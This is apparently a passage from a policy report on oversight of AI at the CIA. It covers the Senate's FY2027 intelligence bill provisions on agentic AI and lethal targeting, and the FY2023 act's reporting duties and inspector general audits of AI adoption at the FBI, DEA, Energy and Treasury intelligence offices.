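The Senate committee approved its 2027 bill 14 to 3. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, said the bill would increase both support for and oversight of the agencies' use of AI (Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)).

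Section 703 would amend section 6702 again. The community's chief AI officer would study whether agencies should mark intelligence that AI has generated or substantially changed, and how to preserve that information as the intelligence moves between offices. Such marks would help a CIA analyst avoid mistaking an AI system's guess for an independent report. The officer would also check that each agency's tests keep up with the capabilities of its systems, and would have 180 days to set up a process for tracking security incidents involving AI.

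The section's longest part covers agentic AI, which it defines as systems that decide what actions to take toward an objective and can carry them out directly. A model that only advises a person does not count. The CIA's language model would fall outside the definition if it only summarized reports, but would probably meet it if it could also search databases and send the results to other offices.

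Intelligence agencies control access to secrets by checking who is asking, which is harder when the user is software. The DNI would have one year to review whether the existing access controls work for AI agents, including whether agencies can trace each action to a cleared person the agent is working for. Until the review was complete, the DNI could not allow departments outside the intelligence community to use its information in agentic systems. This restriction does not appear to cover the CIA's own AI agents.

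After the review, the DNI would issue guidance on agentic AI. The DNI would have to consider requiring logs of what agents do, ways to reverse unauthorized actions, and continuous monitoring for unexpected behavior, but could reject any of these controls. The bill sets no deadline for the guidance.

Section 702 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill covers the use of AI in intelligence that informs lethal targeting. Senator Mark Kelly, a member of the committee, said his provisions were meant to bring transparency and accountability to such uses (Office of Senator Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*). The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) would review the agencies' policies within 60 days and their working methods within 90, then change the policies where appropriate. The bill names the CIA among the agencies the DNI should consult about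 possible errors and how to prevent them.

Section 703 requires the DNI to coordinate the guidance on agentic AI with the directors of the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but does not name the Director of the CIA.

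## What the CIA must report, and what the audits found

In section 6721 of the 2023 act, Congress created three checks on how the intelligence agencies were adopting AI. Each agency's AI lead had to write a report, each agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) had to do an audit, and the DNI has to report every year on the whole intelligence community. The results go to the two intelligence committees and to the defense subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees. Congress did not require anyone to publish them.

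### The three checks

U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (2022) required the CIA's AI lead to report by June 21, 2023, on the agency's efforts to use AI in collecting and analyzing intelligence and in its internal work. The report had to describe the CIA's legal authorities for using AI and its responsibilities for speeding up adoption, and list any resources or powers the agency still needed.

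The CIA's inspector general had until December 23, 2024, to audit the agency and brief the committees on three questions:

- Were the agency's efforts to adopt AI timely, and consistent with the DNI's policies and ethics principles?
- How far had the agency carried out each provision of the act's technology title?
- Which administrative or technical barriers were slowing adoption?

The inspector general had to get input from the offices that handle purchasing, personnel, budgets and operations, and report the results for each separately. This would help the committees see, for example, whether hiring was a bigger obstacle than purchasing. But the questions are mostly about speed and compliance, and an auditor could answer all of them without testing whether any of the agency's AI systems gave accurate results.

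The DNI's yearly reports describe each agency's progress, including the AI systems it adopted, its AI contracts with small and medium-sized technology companies, and the relevant jobs it created or filled. They also assess whether agencies comply with community-wide AI policies and cover foreign adversaries' progress. The DNI may submit them in classified form. The first was due on December 23, 2023, and the fourth and last is due on December 23, 2026. After that, section 6721 requires no further reporting on the CIA's AI.

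The DNI added a smaller reporting duty in February 2024, when he or she delegated other transaction authority to the heads of the agencies on the condition that every agency report by October 30 each year on how it had used the authority. *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), an audit by the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes the terms, which limit each agreement to $75 million. The DNI therefore evidently reads the figure in the statute as a limit on single agreements. The CIA may have little to report, since it can often use its own, older purchasing powers instead.

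### Traces of the CIA's report and audit

Neither the CIA's report nor its inspector general's audit appears to be public. The agency may still have met its deadlines, because the report went to Congress and the law required only a briefing from the inspector general.

The best public evidence of an AI audit at the CIA is a sentence in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The agencies' inspectors general had set up a working group that met monthly and developed a standard framework for their AI audits. According to the report, the group disbanded in October 2024 after its members had finished their AI audits of every agency in the intelligence community, which would include the CIA.

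However, the sentence can't be literally true. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the previous six months, dated October 31, 2024, listed the audit of the DNI's office as ongoing. Other inspectors general issued their final reports that December or later. The sentence may mean that the auditors had finished most of their research, as Treasury's had by September. The CIA's audit was probably well advanced by then, but no public record confirms that the agency's inspector general finished it or briefed Congress on time.

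The Intelligence Community Inspector General, whose office is part of the DNI's, has authority across all 18 agencies but lacks the technical means to directly view most records outside the DNI's office. In its *Semiannual Report* for October 2025 to March 2026, the office complained of "substantive delays" in getting information from agencies and their inspectors general. The unclassified report doesn't say which agencies caused the delays. These limits make the CIA's own inspector general especially important as an independent check on the agency's AI.

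### What auditors found at other agencies

Inspectors general have published detailed audits of four other intelligence offices. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's small intelligence office. The Energy Department's inspector general audited that department's intelligence office. The Treasury inspector general's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) covers the Treasury Department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA).

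| Office | Requirements counted | Met | Dependent on the DNI | Report to Congress due June 21, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 15 | 3 | 10 | Not sent by September 2024 |
| DEA intelligence office | 15 | 4 | 10 | Not sent by September 2024 |
| Energy intelligence office | 13 | 1 | 11 | Not sent at the time of the audit |
| Treasury intelligence office | 23 | 3 | 19 | Sent 33 days late |

The auditors counted the requirements differently, so their totals are only roughly comparable. DOJ OIG marked both of its agencies as having met the requirements of the pilot program for moving prototypes into production, but DOE OIG found that the DNI had not yet issued the guidance agencies needed to submit projects. That guidance was due in June 2023, and DOE OIG did not expect it until 2025. The pilot covers the CIA, so the delay probably affected the CIA too.

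All the auditors found that agencies could not meet most of the requirements until the DNI acted. The DNI was supposed to coordinate or consult with the agencies on 16 of the provisions that Treasury OIG examined, but Treasury staff said the DNI had consulted their office on only two. Treasury's AI lead was waiting for the DNI's guidance before writing an internal AI policy.

The FBI created an AI Ethics Council in 2021 that votes on whether each proposed use of AI meets ethical requirements, and it published its own AI policy in October 2024. The CIA could also have written its own rules while it waited.

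The Intelligence Community Inspector General was much less critical in its audit of the DNI's office, completed in December 2024. The auditors found "some barriers" to faster adoption but made no recommendations because the office was still making progress on the act's requirements. This seems generous, given that DOE OIG was reporting that most of the deadlines had passed. But the full findings are classified and may be more critical than the public summary.

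In September 2024, the DNI's office was drafting a directive on AI for the whole intelligence community. In March 2026, it was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). The office may have issued other policies in between, but some of this work was unfinished more than three years after the 2023 act became law.

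None of the four offices sent its report to Congress on time, although they didn't need the DNI's help to do so. Treasury's acting chief information officer thought he was supposed to write only part of the report. He told auditors he didn't learn until the day it was due that he was responsible for all of it. Treasury OIG recommended a written procedure for assigning such tasks.

The FBI and the Treasury Department's intelligence office had also failed to delegate other transaction authority to the appropriate officials. Treasury OIG did not treat the Treasury office's failure as a formal finding because it had not delayed the office's early planning. But Treasury had not yet drafted its internal rules for using the authority, so delegation alone would not have let the office use it.

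DOJ OIG made five recommendations, including that the FBI finish assessing its AI needs, which involved interviews at every headquarters division and a sample of its 55 field offices. The auditors also wanted an assessment for the DEA's intelligence office. That office reviewed thousands of investigative reports each month and turned them into about 800 intelligence products without automation. Its only AI tool, which summarized foreign reporting on drugs, came from another intelligence agency. The office had no backlog, but the auditors thought AI could free its analysts for other work.

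The Energy Department's inspector general made three recommendations to the department, on completing the overdue report, funding AI and training officials. The department's intelligence office was using other agencies' AI and planning its own, while Treasury's intelligence office had none.

The offices had trouble getting the money and people they needed to adopt AI. Treasury's intelligence office sought funding to explore AI in fiscal year 2025, but the department left that funding out of its budget request. The Justice Department's chief AI officer said the department's biggest AI challenge was recruiting and keeping technical staff, partly because of low pay. The officer acknowledged that the department had not used its legal powers to address this. FBI staff added that many people with the right skills fail the background investigation.

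Software the FBI had already bought could also contain AI, because vendors can build it into a product without disclosing it. The FBI cannot be certain whether AI is there without a "software bill of materials", a list of the product's components that vendors rarely provide. FBI staff could therefore be using AI that the Ethics Council has never reviewed. An FBI official was also concerned that vendors don't have to get independent tests of how accurate these AI features are.

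An audit of the **Defense Intelligence Agency** would probably be a better guide to the CIA, since both agencies combine information from many sources into finished analysis. The DIA's inspector general issued a final report on December 20, 2024, with ten recommendations. That is twice as many as DOJ OIG made, perhaps only because the DIA has more AI to audit. The public summary, DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025), gives neither the recommendations nor the findings.

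### What the audits suggest about the CIA

The CIA almost certainly faced the same delays at the DNI's office. According to DOJ OIG, the policies still missing in September 2024 included those on certifying software, recognizing other agencies' security authorizations and buying commercial products. These policies were supposed to apply across the intelligence community. Most of the act's remedies probably did not exist yet when the CIA's Dan Richard complained in 2023 about how slowly the agency adopted commercial software.

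The audits are weaker evidence about the CIA's performance. The four offices belong to larger departments with other priorities, while the CIA is an independent agency. An FBI official told auditors that other intelligence agencies have research and development budgets for testing new technology and that the FBI does not. The CIA also deals with the intelligence committees constantly, so it may have been better at meeting a reporting deadline than an office in the Energy Department. Still, all four offices missed the deadline, which is a reason not to assume that the CIA met it.

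Some of the barriers probably apply to the CIA. Its recruits must pass demanding security checks, and it buys commercial software that could contain undisclosed AI. Its classified networks may stop that AI from connecting to the vendor, but this would not ensure accurate results.

The audits are also becoming dated. They covered the 2023 act's technology title, and the researchers did most of their work before 2025. The audits therefore do not show how agencies are following the 2026 act's rules on testing and sharing AI, or whether the CIA's new purchasing process has made its AI better or worse. Section 6721 does not require a second round of audits.

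### Newer measurements and reviews

The audit of the DNI's office had some influence. The Intelligence Community Inspector General says the office's earlier discussions with Congress about AI led to several new provisions in the 2026 act, but does not specify which ones.

Section 6621 of that act requires the CIA Director to brief Congress on technology adoption by December 18. It also calls for a single set of metrics within 270 days, by September 14, 2026, which makes it harder for each office to choose the measure that makes it look best. If the metrics are good, the committees could learn more from them than they did from the audits, because an agency can comply with every provision of the 2023 act and still have tools that its officers don't find useful. But the Director has an interest in showing progress, and an adoption metric could reward putting AI into wide use before the agency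 knows how reliable it is.

The Senate's 2027 bill, S. 4615, would add reviews of two more specific subjects. Under section 702 of the bill, the DNI would review practices in AI and lethal targeting, where an error could kill the wrong person. An inspector general would be more independent, because the DNI leads the community under review.

Section 705 provides for a review of novel uses of AI, and refers to the inventory each agency keeps of its AI uses. The FBI's experience suggests that compiling a complete inventory takes a lot of work. In March 2024, the FBI asked its staff about systems that use computer vision, which identifies people and objects in images. It asked about other kinds of AI in August, and in November it began collecting details of each use. Even then, it could have missed AI that vendors built into their products without disclosing it. The CIA could have the same problem,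 and a review that relied on its inventory would miss any AI the agency did not know it was using.
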